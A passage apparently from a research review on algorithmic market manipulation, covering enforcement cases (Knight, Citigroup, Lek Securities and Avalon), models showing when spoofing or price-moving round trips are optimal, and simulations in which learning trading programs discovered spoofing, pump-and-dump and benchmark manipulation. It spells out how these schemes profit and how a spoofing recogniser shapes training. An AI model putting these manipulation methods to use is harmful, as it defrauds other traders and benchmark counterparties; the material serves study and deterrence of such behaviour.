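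A broker is not liable for every accident, since its controls only have to be reasonable. In Knight's case the SEC could point to simple precautions that would have helped. A second technician could have spotted the missed server. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

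Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the rule.

### Citigroup's mistaken sale

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business gave the wrong instruction to a trading algorithm that was working properly, whereas at Knight the software was faulty. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, and the order system created a basket worth $444 billion.

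A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. A last window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further controls stopped another $7 billion, and the rest went to an algorithm that divides large orders into pieces and sells them over the day. As the selling began, other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. After 14 minutes, the trader cancelled what was left, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of continental European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

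The FCA did not suggest that anyone had tried to move the market. It fined the firm £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling, for lack of care, poor risk management, and breaking a rule that trading systems must prevent erroneous orders and must not contribute to a disorderly market. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none, which made it difficult to argue that requiring one was unreasonable. The bank's monitoring also failed. One team did not pass on 284 alerts, and another sent its first email about the sale 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of British banks, fined the firm another £33.9 million for the same failings, partly under its own rules on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

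### Lek Securities and its customer

Lek Securities, a small New York broker, was held responsible for deliberate manipulation by its customer Avalon. Avalon was a trading firm run from Kyiv, and its traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, reached American exchanges through its account at Lek. The SEC's *Complaint* (2017) alleged that they had layered hundreds of thousands of times between 2010 and 2016. On 1 November 2012, for instance, one trader took 17 seconds to enter 67 orders at falling prices, each to sell 100 shares of Cerner. The trader bought 1,200 shares about ten cents below the earlier best offer and cancelled the remaining false orders.

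Avalon's purpose was fairly clear. One of its owners wrote to a recruit that it was "one of the very few places that still allow layering", and it charged its traders more for layering than for other strategies. In a second scheme, Avalon traded shares at a loss to move the price of options on them. It once lost $29,707 on shares of the shoe company Deckers and made $54,640 on the options.

The broker's responsibility was harder to show. In May 2012 a trader had emailed its chief executive, Samuel Lek, to explain the method, including the hundreds of orders to "push stock price and then cancel them". Lek replied that regulators considered this illegal and that he disagreed with them. The trader's group opened accounts through Avalon the next month. In July 2013 the Bats exchange told Lek Securities that it had seen 1,700 instances in two days, and the firm rerouted Avalon's orders from Bats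 to other exchanges.

Lek introduced a control against layering in February 2013. The program counted a trader's buy and sell orders and blocked further orders on one side when the difference reached 10. Avalon complained, and within the month Lek raised the threshold for Avalon's account to 100. The control also worked only if the real order came first, so a trader could avoid it by placing the false orders first, as the email had described.

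NYSE reported that Lek Securities sent 0.07% of all order flow across the exchanges that FINRA monitored but almost 15% of the false orders. About one in 13 of its orders was false, compared with one in 3,143 at other firms.

The SEC charged the broker, Lek Securities, with participating in Avalon's manipulation and assisting it, so it alleged that the firm and its chief executive, Samuel Lek, knew of the layering or were reckless in not knowing. The stock exchanges and FINRA made the same accusation, but they also charged breaches of the Market Access Rule and of their own supervision rules, which depended on whether the firm's controls were reasonable. NYSE wrote that Lek's conduct in relation to the deficient controls was consistent with "at the least, negligence or recklessness". Negligence, a lack of reasonable care, would not have been enough to make him an accomplice to the layering.

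The SEC (2019) announced that both Leks had settled and admitted that Avalon's trading was illegal, and that Lek Securities would accept an independent monitor for three years. Avalon and its two principals went to trial, and a jury found them liable in November 2019. Judge Cote, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, first ordered them to pay penalties of $5 million each and to give up about $4.5 million in profits. An amended judgment raised the penalties to $7.5 million each, and an appeal court upheld that judgment in June 2022, according to the SEC (2022).

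### The duty to supervise in futures markets

In futures markets the nearest equivalent is the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, which requires firms registered with the Commission to supervise diligently how their partners, officers, employees and agents handle accounts and conduct the rest of the firm's business. The Commission can prove a breach by showing either that the firm's system of supervision was inadequate or that the firm did not operate it diligently. *Remarks of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before Energy Risk USA, Houston, Texas* (Behnam, 2018) describes a bank that did not follow up most of the alerts its surveillance software raised about possible spoofing in precious metals.

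The Commission does not need to prove that anyone spoofed. In the same speech Behnam, then one of its commissioners, said that the intent behind a spoofing violation "still requires a human", while the duty to supervise is a separate requirement. *CFTC puts new spin on spoofing cases*, an article on the speech in the trade magazine Energy Risk, concluded that the Commission could charge a firm under 166.3 when it could not prove intent to spoof. The SEC's general provision on failure to supervise is narrower. It applies only if somebody under the firm's supervision broke the law, as slides by FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade body, point out.

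The CFTC has also applied the futures rule without identifying any manipulation. Its *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024) found that the bank had failed to feed billions of order messages into its surveillance system between 2014 and 2021. On one US exchange it missed more than 99% of the messages, largely from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through the bank. Its staff had assumed that data coming straight from an exchange was complete and did not need checking. They discovered the gap in 2021 while connecting a new exchange, nine months after the bank had settled a spoofing case in which it described its improved surveillance to the Commission. The penalty was $200 million, half of which the bank could offset with payments to other regulators.

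Supervision charges have become common. FIA (2025) counted roughly $500 million in penalties and returned profits in fiscal year 2023, nearly 80% of it from supervision-related claims. It is less certain how often the CFTC will bring these charges now. Its current chairman wants the "minimum effective dose of regulation", according to *CFTC Enforcement*, the law firm Paul, Weiss' review of 2025.

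### How the penalties compare

| Who paid | For what | State of mind charged | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Faulty router | None | $12 million, consultant |
| Citigroup (UK) | Mistaken basket sale | None | £61.6 million from two regulators |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | Orders it did not monitor | None | $200 million, consultant |
| Lek Securities and its chief executive, exchanges' case | Weak controls and supervision, helping Avalon | None for the controls | $900,000, lifetime bar for the chief executive |
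| Lek Securities and its chief executive, SEC's case | Helping Avalon | Knowledge or recklessness | About $1.9 million, bar with a right to reapply after ten years |
| Avalon and its two principals | Layering and moving option prices | Knowledge or recklessness | $7.5 million each |

Fines for carelessness are at least as large as those for deliberate manipulation. Athena paid $1 million for deliberately moving closing prices. In May 2026, a former head of a bank's interest-rate desk paid $200,000 to settle a case over about 50 spoofs in Treasury futures (Orrick, 2026). Firm size explains much of the difference, but not all. FTF News reported that Citigroup paid the CFTC $25 million in 2017 after five of its traders spoofed more than 2,500 times. Citigroup's British fines for one typing error came to more than that.

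The sanctions differ in kind. Nobody went to prison for poor controls, while Coscia got three years for deliberate manipulation. Neither the Knight order nor the British notices penalised the technician, the trader or their managers. Samuel Lek did lose his career, partly for failures of supervision, but he had ignored years of warnings.

Knight and Citigroup also had no profit to give up. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss from the accident, so most of the deterrence came from the loss.

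### How far the cases carry over to programs that learn

A program that discovers manipulation is maximizing the reward it was given rather than malfunctioning, and the firm makes money. Knight's managers saw a huge unwanted position and had a strong reason to stop the program, though they took 45 minutes to do so. A firm whose program has learned to spoof sees a profitable month and may not investigate the cause.

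The controls in the Knight and Citigroup cases would probably not catch a program that places false orders on its own. Most of them look for orders that are too large, too numerous or different from what someone requested. The SEC suggested, for instance, that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That check works because the incoming orders determine what the router should send. No such benchmark exists for a program that chooses its own orders, and a false order for 20,000 shares may be well within every limit.

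Brokers' legal duties carry over to learning programs better than the controls do. The Market Access Rule also covers compliance with trading rules, and the exchanges applied it to Lek Securities because the broker had no effective check for layering. A broker that put a learning program into the market without such a check would be open to the same charge, whatever anyone intended. It could argue that a spoof without intent breaks no law, so its controls had nothing to prevent. That might defeat a charge under the SEC's narrower supervision provision, but it is a weak defence under the Market Access Rule or Regulation 166.3, because neither depends on a proven offence by somebody else. FINRA's rule against layering patterns does not mention intent.

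The closest parallel in these cases is Lek's decision to loosen the threshold on a control that interfered with a profitable customer. A deployer would be making a similar choice if it found that a limit on cancellations cut a program's earnings and raised the limit without asking what the cancelled orders were for. Regulators would then have a record of a person's decision, which the program's orders alone would not provide.

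These duties leave gaps. The Market Access Rule binds brokers and Regulation 166.3 binds registered firms, so someone who runs a trading agent from a personal account owes neither duty, although their broker may. Some lawyers therefore want to extend supervisory liability. The "reasonable" standard is also harder to apply to a learning program than to a missed server, because investigators must identify which test would have revealed a tactic nobody had thought of. A firm that ran every sensible test would probably have met both duties even if its program learned to spoof, and without a violation an American regulator would have no obvious basis for taking the profits.

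## Mathematical models of when manipulation pays

A learning program that trains well ends up with whatever behaviour earns the highest reward. If the most profitable plan in a market includes false orders, or trades made only to move the price, the program will find that plan, though a poorer learner may miss it. Mathematicians can therefore study part of the problem without training a program, by describing a market and a reward and working out the best plan.

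### A market maker with seven possible actions

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, modelled a market maker who leaves her decisions to a learning algorithm. Time runs in short steps, for example of one second. At each step the algorithm receives the number of shares she holds and the tilt of the order book, which is

tilt = (shares at the best bid − shares at the best offer) / (shares at the best bid + shares at the best offer)

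The book is buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between.

The algorithm then picks one of seven actions. It can place a limit order for one share at the best bid or the best offer, place a large limit order at either price, buy or sell one share immediately with a market order, or do nothing. Every limit order expires at the end of the step.

Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the algorithm places a large order on one side and then, in the next step, an order on the other side. None of the listed actions is itself a spoof, and the algorithm never decides to cancel anything. Large and small orders expire in the same way, so the model has no equivalent of the cancellation rules that helped to convict Coscia.

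The market maker's reward at each step is the change in her wealth minus a penalty, α × (shares held)². The penalty for holding four shares is therefore sixteen times the penalty for holding one. Her inventory aversion, α, measures how much she dislikes holding a position. She earns half the spread when one of her limit orders trades and pays half the spread when she places a market order. The model's price is as likely to rise as to fall, so a position earns nothing on average, and the penalty makes her prefer to hold none.

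Spoofing works in this model because other traders respond to the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.060 a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.525 a second when it was buy-heavy. The orders in a buy-heavy book were smaller on average, 62 shares against 146, but the total volume of buying was still nearly four times as high. Market orders to sell showed the reverse pattern. A limit order to sell therefore trades more easily in a buy-heavy book. Cartea and colleagues estimated the chance that a one-share Apple order, starting at the back of the queue, would trade within a second.

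| Apple, one second | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to buy | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |
| Order to sell | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |

The model also assumes that a large buy order makes the book buy-heavy in the next step, although the order has expired by then. Cartea and colleagues justify this by pointing out that, in the data, other traders add orders to the heavier side, and that those traders take time to react. This delay lets the algorithm profit in one step from an order it placed in the step before.

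### One state worked through

Suppose the market maker holds two Apple shares and the book is sell-heavy. She could offer one share now and another a second later. According to estimates in García Arenas (2025), *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, an Oxford thesis that revises the model, if she leaves the book alone it stays sell-heavy with probability 0.42, turns neutral with probability 0.37 and turns buy-heavy with probability 0.21. Her second sell order has an average chance of being filled of 0.42 × 0.1048 + 0.37 × 0.1286 + 0.21 × 0.1910, or about 0.132.

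She could instead place a buy order first and a sell order second. The table compares these plans over two seconds. Income is in half-spreads. The last column is the sum of the expected squared holdings after each step, and multiplying it by α gives the penalty.

| Plan | Chance that the first order trades | Chance that the second order trades | Expected income | Squared holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
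| Sell one, then sell one | 0.105 | 0.132 | 0.237 | 7.0 |
| Buy one, then sell one | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.351 | 9.7 |
| Large buy order, then sell one | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.411 | 9.5 |

The last two rows differ only in the size of the buy order. In the model, at most one share of a large order can trade, so the large order earns no more in its own step than the small one. But it makes the following sell order 45% more likely to trade. An algorithm that values an action by its reward plus the value of the situation it leads to will credit the large order with that advantage, even without information about why the buyers came.

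The spoof earns 0.174 half-spreads more than simply selling and adds about 2.5 to the squared holdings. Over these two seconds it pays if α is below about 0.07 half-spreads, or roughly 0.04 cents for Apple. Over a longer period the limit on α is lower, because the spoofer still holds 2.03 shares on average at the end of the two seconds, compared with 1.76 for the plain seller.

Cartea and colleagues proved a general version of this. The theorem first requires that sell orders trade more easily as the book becomes more buy-heavy, and buy orders as it becomes more sell-heavy. It then adds two conditions:

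- C1: in a buy-heavy book, an order to sell is more likely to trade than an order to buy.
- C2: in a sell-heavy book, an order to buy is more likely to trade than an order to sell.

For Apple at one second, the two sides of C1 are 0.1910 and 0.1180, and those of C2 are 0.2196 and 0.1048, so both conditions hold. When they do, the best plan includes spoofing for some range of α. Any algorithm that finds the best plan for an α in that range will spoof, whatever learning method it uses.

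### When the market maker wants the large order to trade

The paper labels a spoofing sequence type I if the large order does not trade and type II if it does. In both types, the market maker then places the order on the other side. The labels do not depend on which outcome she prefers.

In the usual spoof, the trader wants to sell shares, and an unwanted trade on her large buy order leaves her with one more. If α is small, she may want that order to trade. In a sell-heavy book it has a good chance of doing so, which earns her half the spread. The order also attracts buyers, and she can offer them the share she just bought by placing a large sell order. That order makes the book sell-heavy again, so she can repeat the process. Ignoring the inventory penalty, the probabilities for Apple imply that alternating this way earns 0.205 half-spreads a second, compared with 0.182 for a market maker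 who always places a one-share order on the side where it trades more easily and never tilts the book.

Cartea and colleagues calculated the preferences of a market maker holding two shares in a sell-heavy book, using five-second time steps. For Amazon, spoofing was optimal only at values of α where she would prefer the large order to be filled. For Cisco, she preferred the order to be filled at low values of α but not at higher ones.

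García Arenas reserves the word "spoofing" for orders the trader would rather not see trade, and calls the other practice manipulation for a round-trip trade. Market makers also buy from one person and sell to another, but García Arenas argues that only one share of the large order can trade, so its size helps the trader only through the tilt. This holds in the model because of the one-share cap. On a real exchange, a larger order can earn more by trading more, which gives its owner an innocent reason for the size. The American futures statute, which depends on the intent to cancel, would also be hard to apply to such orders.

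### The Nasdaq test

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, with time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. C1 and C2 held in all 18 combinations, but the margins varied a lot. Buy orders were only about 9% more likely to trade than sell orders in a sell-heavy Microsoft book over five seconds, but five times as likely in a sell-heavy Cisco book over half a second.

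C1 and C2 require little more than that traders respond to the balance of the order book, so they probably hold in any active market. The theorem shows that some range of α leads to spoofing, but the test does not establish that real firms use values in that range.

The test also measured how traders behaved around ordinary imbalances, most of them presumably genuine. A book is often buy-heavy because buyers are already arriving, perhaps after good news, and they would have come without the imbalance. A false order might therefore attract fewer buyers than the table's probabilities imply, though it must attract some, because Coscia's programs made money.

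García Arenas's later version of the theorem adds two conditions. C3 allows for large orders that sometimes fail to tilt the book, but requires them to succeed more often than the book would tilt by itself. For most of the stocks, the proof still works if large orders fail up to 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit is only 4% to 20%, because their books rarely swing from one side to the other. C4 requires sell orders in a buy-heavy book to be about as likely to trade as buy orders in a sell-heavy one. Microsoft fails C4 at half a second, where the two probabilities are 0.133 and 0.122, so the revised theorem covers 17 of the 18 combinations. Manipulation could still be possible in the Microsoft case, since the conditions are sufficient for it but not necessary.

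García Arenas also relaxed several of the simplifications. Manipulation remained optimal in numerical examples with a fixed closing time, a trend in the price, orders at three price levels on each side, and large orders of which two units could trade. Two units is still a small risk compared with the thousands of shares a real spoofer might have to deliver.

### Two market makers

In an extension of the model, Cartea and colleagues let two market makers trade in the same book, one with ten times the inventory aversion of the other. If they place large orders on opposite sides, the orders offset each other and the book does not tilt. Each algorithm first worked out its best plan as if it had no rival. In some runs, the two then kept learning by trial and error against each other.

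For Cisco, with one-second steps and each market maker starting with four shares, the solo plans averaged 14.7 and 12.6 spoofing sequences in 50 steps. About 1.8% of the large orders met an opposing one. After the algorithms had learned against each other, the more cautious market maker made no spoofing sequences, the other made 13.0, and no large orders met. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one algorithm benefits from the order-book imbalance that the other creates. When both started with no shares, each took advantage of the other's false orders.

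The algorithms exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. A market maker could therefore profit regularly from spoofing while its own orders looked entirely legitimate. But the extension ignores competition for places in the queue, which would reduce what two firms could gain from the same tilt in a real order book.

### Round trips that move the price

A trader can also manipulate with real trades only, by buying to push the price up and then selling at the higher price. Normally this fails, because the selling pushes the price back down. It can succeed if large trades move the price less per share than small ones. A dynamic arbitrage exists if a trader can buy and sell over several steps, finish with no position, and expect a profit. Huberman and Stanzl formally defined this opportunity in 2004, and Gatheral explored it in continuous time in 2010.

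Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, worked out when this happens in a simple market, and also trained a program that found such round trips from data. If the trader buys a volume v in one step, the market price permanently rises by

f(v) = θ × v^δ

and a sale of the same size lowers it by the same amount. Random noise comes on top. The trader also pays a temporary cost: the price of the trade itself is worse than the last market price by κ × v. The exponent δ determines whether manipulation can pay. If δ is 1, a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far. If δ is between 0 and 1, it moves the price less than twice as far.

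The simplest manipulation uses two speeds. The trader buys v units in each of the first n steps out of T, then sells everything at an even pace in the remaining T − n steps. The expected gain is

gain = A × v^(1+δ) − B × v²

where

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ × [n + n²/(T − n)]

A captures the profit from moving the price and B the temporary costs. When A is positive, the best buying speed is

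v = [(1 + δ) × A / (2B)]^(1/(1−δ))

There is no formula for the best n, so one tries each value in turn.

Tsaknaki and colleagues used T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. With n = 17, A is 0.01235 and B is 0.02678, so the trader buys about 0.218 units in each of 17 steps, about 3.7 units in total, and then sells about 0.926 units in each of four steps.

Each purchase raises the price by 0.000086. Each sale is 4.25 times as large but lowers the price by only 0.000099. Before temporary costs, the trader buys at an average of 0.00069 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00131 above it, earning 0.0023 on the 3.7 units. Temporary costs take 0.0013, leaving an expected gain of about 0.0010. Buying for 18 steps and selling in three earns very slightly more, and varying the speed from step to step can earn more still.

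The gain depends heavily on δ. With δ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.00006, roughly a nineteenth of the earlier gain. With δ = 1 the formula reduces to v² × nT/(T − n) × (θ/2 − κ). The plan then loses money whenever κ is more than half of θ, so it loses money here, where κ is three times θ.

The program that Larsen and Veiby exploited in Oslo was close to the other extreme, δ = 0, and their small purchases followed by a large sale match the strategy the formula gives. Like Larsen and Veiby, a program following the two-speed plan would place no false orders and honour every trade.

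Even when the arbitrage exists, it may be too small to detect amid price noise. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their highest noise level on Microsoft's volatility in April 2018. At that level, the profit from a single two-speed round trip had a standard deviation of 0.144, about 140 times the expected gain. In 1,000 test runs, even the plans calculated with full knowledge of the market made no statistically significant profit. A trader would need more than 70,000 round trips to distinguish the gain from luck. With about an eighth of the noise, around 1,000 would be enough.

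### When manipulation stops paying

In both models, the best plan is honest beyond certain limits. In the order-book model, a market maker who is averse enough to holding inventory never spoofs, because the false order might trade. Cartea and colleagues derived a value of α that guarantees this. For Apple at one second, it is about nine times the spread, or 11 cents. They also note that in practice α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the market maker would not want to make markets at all. The guarantee therefore covers only traders who would hardly trade. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the true threshold may be far lower, but a deployer could not rely on ordinary caution about inventory to prevent spoofing.

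Spoofing also disappears as the spread shrinks towards zero. Limit orders then earn nothing and market orders cost nothing, so anyone who wants to sell can just use a market order. Real spreads cannot shrink that far, because prices move in fixed steps. Cisco's average spread was almost exactly one price step, the minimum, and C1 and C2 still held.

Neither model includes penalties or anyone watching for abuse. An earlier model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), which gives the trader the option to spoof, does include a fine. According to Cartea's (2020) summary for an Oxford talk, the trader spoofs less as the expected fine (roughly the fine times the chance of getting caught) rises, and stops if it is large enough. Coscia's penalties and returned profits came to about 3.2 times his gain, so, leaving aside his prison sentence, repeating his scheme would have been profitable on average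 if the chance of getting caught was below about 31%. A learning program responds to fines only if its deployer writes them into the reward or it encounters them during training, and simulated markets usually have no regulator.

The other traders in both models never change their behaviour. In the order-book model, they keep following the tilt however often it misleads them. García Arenas acknowledges that the probabilities would shift if people adapted, and that the adjustments might or might not settle down. In the round-trip model, the price ends about 0.001 higher than it started, although the manipulator holds nothing and no news has arrived. Anyone who recognised the pattern could sell at the inflated price, which would shrink the manipulator's profit.

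Adaptation need not eliminate spoofing, however. García Arenas describes a model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing survives in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour. Spoofing in this model slows the adjustment of prices to news, makes them more volatile and widens the spread. If spreads widened, spoofing would pay for a larger range of α in Cartea and colleagues' model, so one firm's manipulation could make another firm's more attractive. But a study of Canadian shares that García Arenas cites found no strong sign of wider spreads, though it confirmed the slower adjustment and the higher volatility.

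## Simulations in which trading programs learned to manipulate

The mathematical models assume a trader who knows how the market works. To see what trading programs learn without that knowledge, researchers have trained them in simulated markets. The most useful experiments include a comparison case, such as the same program in a market that does not react to its trades, because a program that moves prices may be trading badly rather than manipulating the market.

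### Spoofing as a ready-made move

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), a simulated trader can choose to spoof. It holds two futures contracts in a rising market, and its goal is to own more of both. The model represents the market as a grid with two rows of three squares, each standing for a combination of holdings. Buying one contract moves the trader up, buying the other moves it right, and selling moves it back. One square is closed because nobody is offering the contract the trader would need to get there. Each honest move has a manipulative version, in which the trader places and cancels a large false order before making the real trade. If the trader uses a manipulative move to enter the closed square, that square opens and another one closes.

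She loses 1 for each move and gains 1 for being at the goal in the top right corner, and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 5%. From the top left, the honest route goes around the closed square in four moves, while the spoofing route goes straight across in two. If the goal keeps giving 1 at every later step, reaching it is worth 20, which makes the spoofing route worth 16.10 and the honest route 12.58.

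The researchers next raised the cost of every manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, to represent fines, and honest moves became best from every square. This increase was barely enough, because the spoof saves 3.52 at the original cost and so stops being worthwhile only once its cost passes 4.52. The model also fines every spoof. If a regulator caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be about 35. Making the spoof unreliable was a weaker deterrent. Even when the false order opened the square only one time in ten, spoofing was still among the best moves from several squares.

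Martínez-Miranda and colleagues got similar results for pinging, which means placing orders between the best bid and the best offer and cancelling them almost immediately to find large hidden orders. They also compared strategies on real share-index prices over 92-day periods in rising markets. Buying and holding earned 5.83% on average, honest active trading 6.85% and spoofing 7.68%. Spoofing's advantage over honest trading came from the boost the simulation gave to manipulative trades, and it was small compared with the standard deviation of about six percentage points.

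In this experiment, the researchers supplied both the spoof and its effect on the market, so the program did not discover either one. They also chose the grid carefully, and say that manipulation might not have been optimal in other grids. The experiment is still useful for its calculations about deterrence, which are simple enough to check by hand.

### A pump and dump that nobody supplied

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes a trading program that was not given manipulation as an explicit option. The program's goal is profit, and it can act 800 times, once every ten time steps. The simulated market has 900 traders, including trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising.

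The trading program learned through a genetic algorithm, which keeps a large set of candidate strategies, scores each one by running it, and builds the next set by combining and randomly altering the best. With 10,000 candidates and 1,500 rounds, the search ran the simulated market 15 million times.

The best-performing strategy was a pump and dump. The program's buying started a rise, the trend followers extended it, and the program sold to them. Its trades made the price swing more widely than it did without the program. Because all of these trades were real, the strategy is close to what the European Commission calls momentum ignition, and a surveillance system that looks for cancelled orders would not have detected it.

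For comparison, Mizuta ran the search again in a market where the program's trades had no effect on prices, and the search found no manipulation. Firms often test strategies this way by replaying recorded prices, a practice called backtesting.

Backtesting therefore offers some protection against learned manipulation, but a program trained that way will also underestimate the cost of its own large orders. A firm that wants to place large orders has a commercial reason to make the training market react to them, and the genetic algorithm exploited that reaction. The protection also ends if the program keeps learning after the firm puts it into a live market.

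### A position outside the market

A program may have a reason to move a price even when the trades that move it lose money. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, who also holds a position outside the market that pays according to a benchmark. The benchmark is the average price of all trades over 10,000 time steps. Each trader can hold at most 10 units of the asset, and the manipulator's outside position is equivalent to 40 units.

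The traders in this market follow simple rules. Each ordinary trader forms a rough estimate of the asset's value, which stays around 100,000, and quotes a price at a random distance from it. The manipulator does the same and then shifts its price in the direction that helps its outside position. It could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, and the ordinary traders could choose how readily to accept others' offers. The researchers then looked for equilibria, in which no trader gains by switching strategy, using at least 50,000 simulated runs for each combination of strategies. Every market they tried had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

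Compared with the same market without manipulation, the manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more than that on its outside position. The ordinary traders also did better, because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Combined gains from trading fell, however, because this subsidy led traders into positions they would not otherwise have wanted. The losers were whoever held the other side of the benchmark contract, who may not have been watching this market. Coscia's victims noticed that something was wrong, and some of them left, but the traders in this market had no reason to complain.

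As a simplified example, suppose a manipulator has an outside position of 40 units. During the period that sets the benchmark, 30 units trade, and the manipulator overpays by 100 for one of them. The average price rises by 100/30, or 3.3, so the outside position gains 133. If 50 units had traded, the position would have gained only 80, less than the manipulator overpaid. Leaving aside any effect on the prices other people pay, moving the benchmark is therefore profitable only if the outside position is larger than the volume that sets it. SEBI's case against Jane Street depends on a similar disproportion between the options and the shares.

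In the 2019 experiment, a person had written the manipulator's pricing rule. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) estimates what each action is worth. The manipulator again gave up trading profit to gain more on its outside holdings, at the expense of the people on the other side of the benchmark.

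The reward in this design accurately measures the manipulator's wealth, which is its trading profit plus 40 times the benchmark. A deployer could remove the incentive to manipulate by rewarding the program only for its trading profit. But a firm usually wants a trading program to account for the firm's other holdings, for example to reduce risk across the whole business, so the safer reward would make the program less useful.

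### Learning to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) asked whether an honest developer could accidentally create a spoofing program. The simulated exchange had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 quoted at random around a private valuation, 500 traded whenever the price moved away from their own valuation, and ten were high-frequency traders who forecast the next price move from the balance of the order book. A false order could directly mislead only the high-frequency traders.

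The program chose among six actions:

- buy a fixed number of shares at once
- place a limit order to buy, slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares
- cancel its waiting orders
- cancel them and place them again at the new price
- do nothing

The program's only inputs were the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it owned shares and whether the market had moved since it placed an order. Its reward was the profit or loss in dollars each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, then tested it for ten more.

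None of the six actions is illegal, and the reward has no term for the other traders. Still, the fifth action keeps a buy order close to the market while the price moves, much as Sarao's layering function did with his sell orders, so one could say that the program was given a tool for spoofing. The same action would be equally natural in a market maker's program.

For comparison, Byrd wrote two sets of trading rules, one honest and one spoofing, using the same six actions. He also trained a restricted learner that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. The table shows each program's average profit and the score, from 0 to 1, that a separate spoofing recogniser gave its orders.

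| Program | Average profit per day | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner with three actions | $405 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same, with the recogniser altering its choices | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| The same, with the recogniser reducing its rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 |

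The program with all six actions learned to spoof. It made its money mainly from the high-frequency traders, and its sequences of orders resembled those of a program written by a person to spoof. Byrd fixed the size of its limit orders, so it never chose order size, the choice that did most to expose Coscia. He tried six sizes, from 750 to 2,500 shares. The figure of $61,764 is for orders of 2,500 shares, and the best result was $120,997, with orders of 1,500 shares. The program also had rare but very large losses, probably when a false order was filled by accident.

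Byrd's average profits and losses for the different groups of traders add up to almost exactly zero, so the money some groups lost can be traced to the groups that gained it. With orders of 1,500 shares, the ten high-frequency traders together lost about $5.0 million a day. The spoofing program took 2.4% of this, and the rest went to the thousand other traders, who had only traded at the prices the misled programs offered. A spoofer's gain can therefore be a small part of the harm. The judge who sentenced Coscia used his gain in place of his victims' losses, and in this simulated market that method would have understated the losses by a factor of about 40.

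### A recogniser that steers the program away

Byrd first built the recogniser to detect spoofing. He ran the simulated market with a hand-written spoofer in it and cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. This produced about 2.6 million sequences, 84,666 of them from the spoofer. He then trained several neural networks to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the others. In a test on about 520,000 sequences held out from training, the network he chose raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoof.

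The detector needed only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. When it used order size alone, it caught about 8% of the spoofs. Size was among the strongest evidence against Coscia, so this result probably reflects the simulator more than real markets. The test was also easy, because the same hand-written program generated the spoofs for both training and testing.

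Byrd then used the recogniser while the learner was training, in two alternative ways. One of them reduces the reward:

new reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

A sale that earns $1,000 at the end of a sequence with a score of 0.8 counts as only $200. Losses count in full.

The other way changes how the learner chooses actions. The ordinary learner picks an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate of what the action is worth. The guided learner first calculates what the recogniser's score would be if that action came next, then multiplies Q by one minus that score. If two actions have estimates of 2 and 1, the ordinary learner picks the better one 73% of the time. If the better one would complete a sequence with a score of 0.9, its estimate shrinks to 0.2 while the other's stays at 1, and the guided learner picks it 31% of the time.

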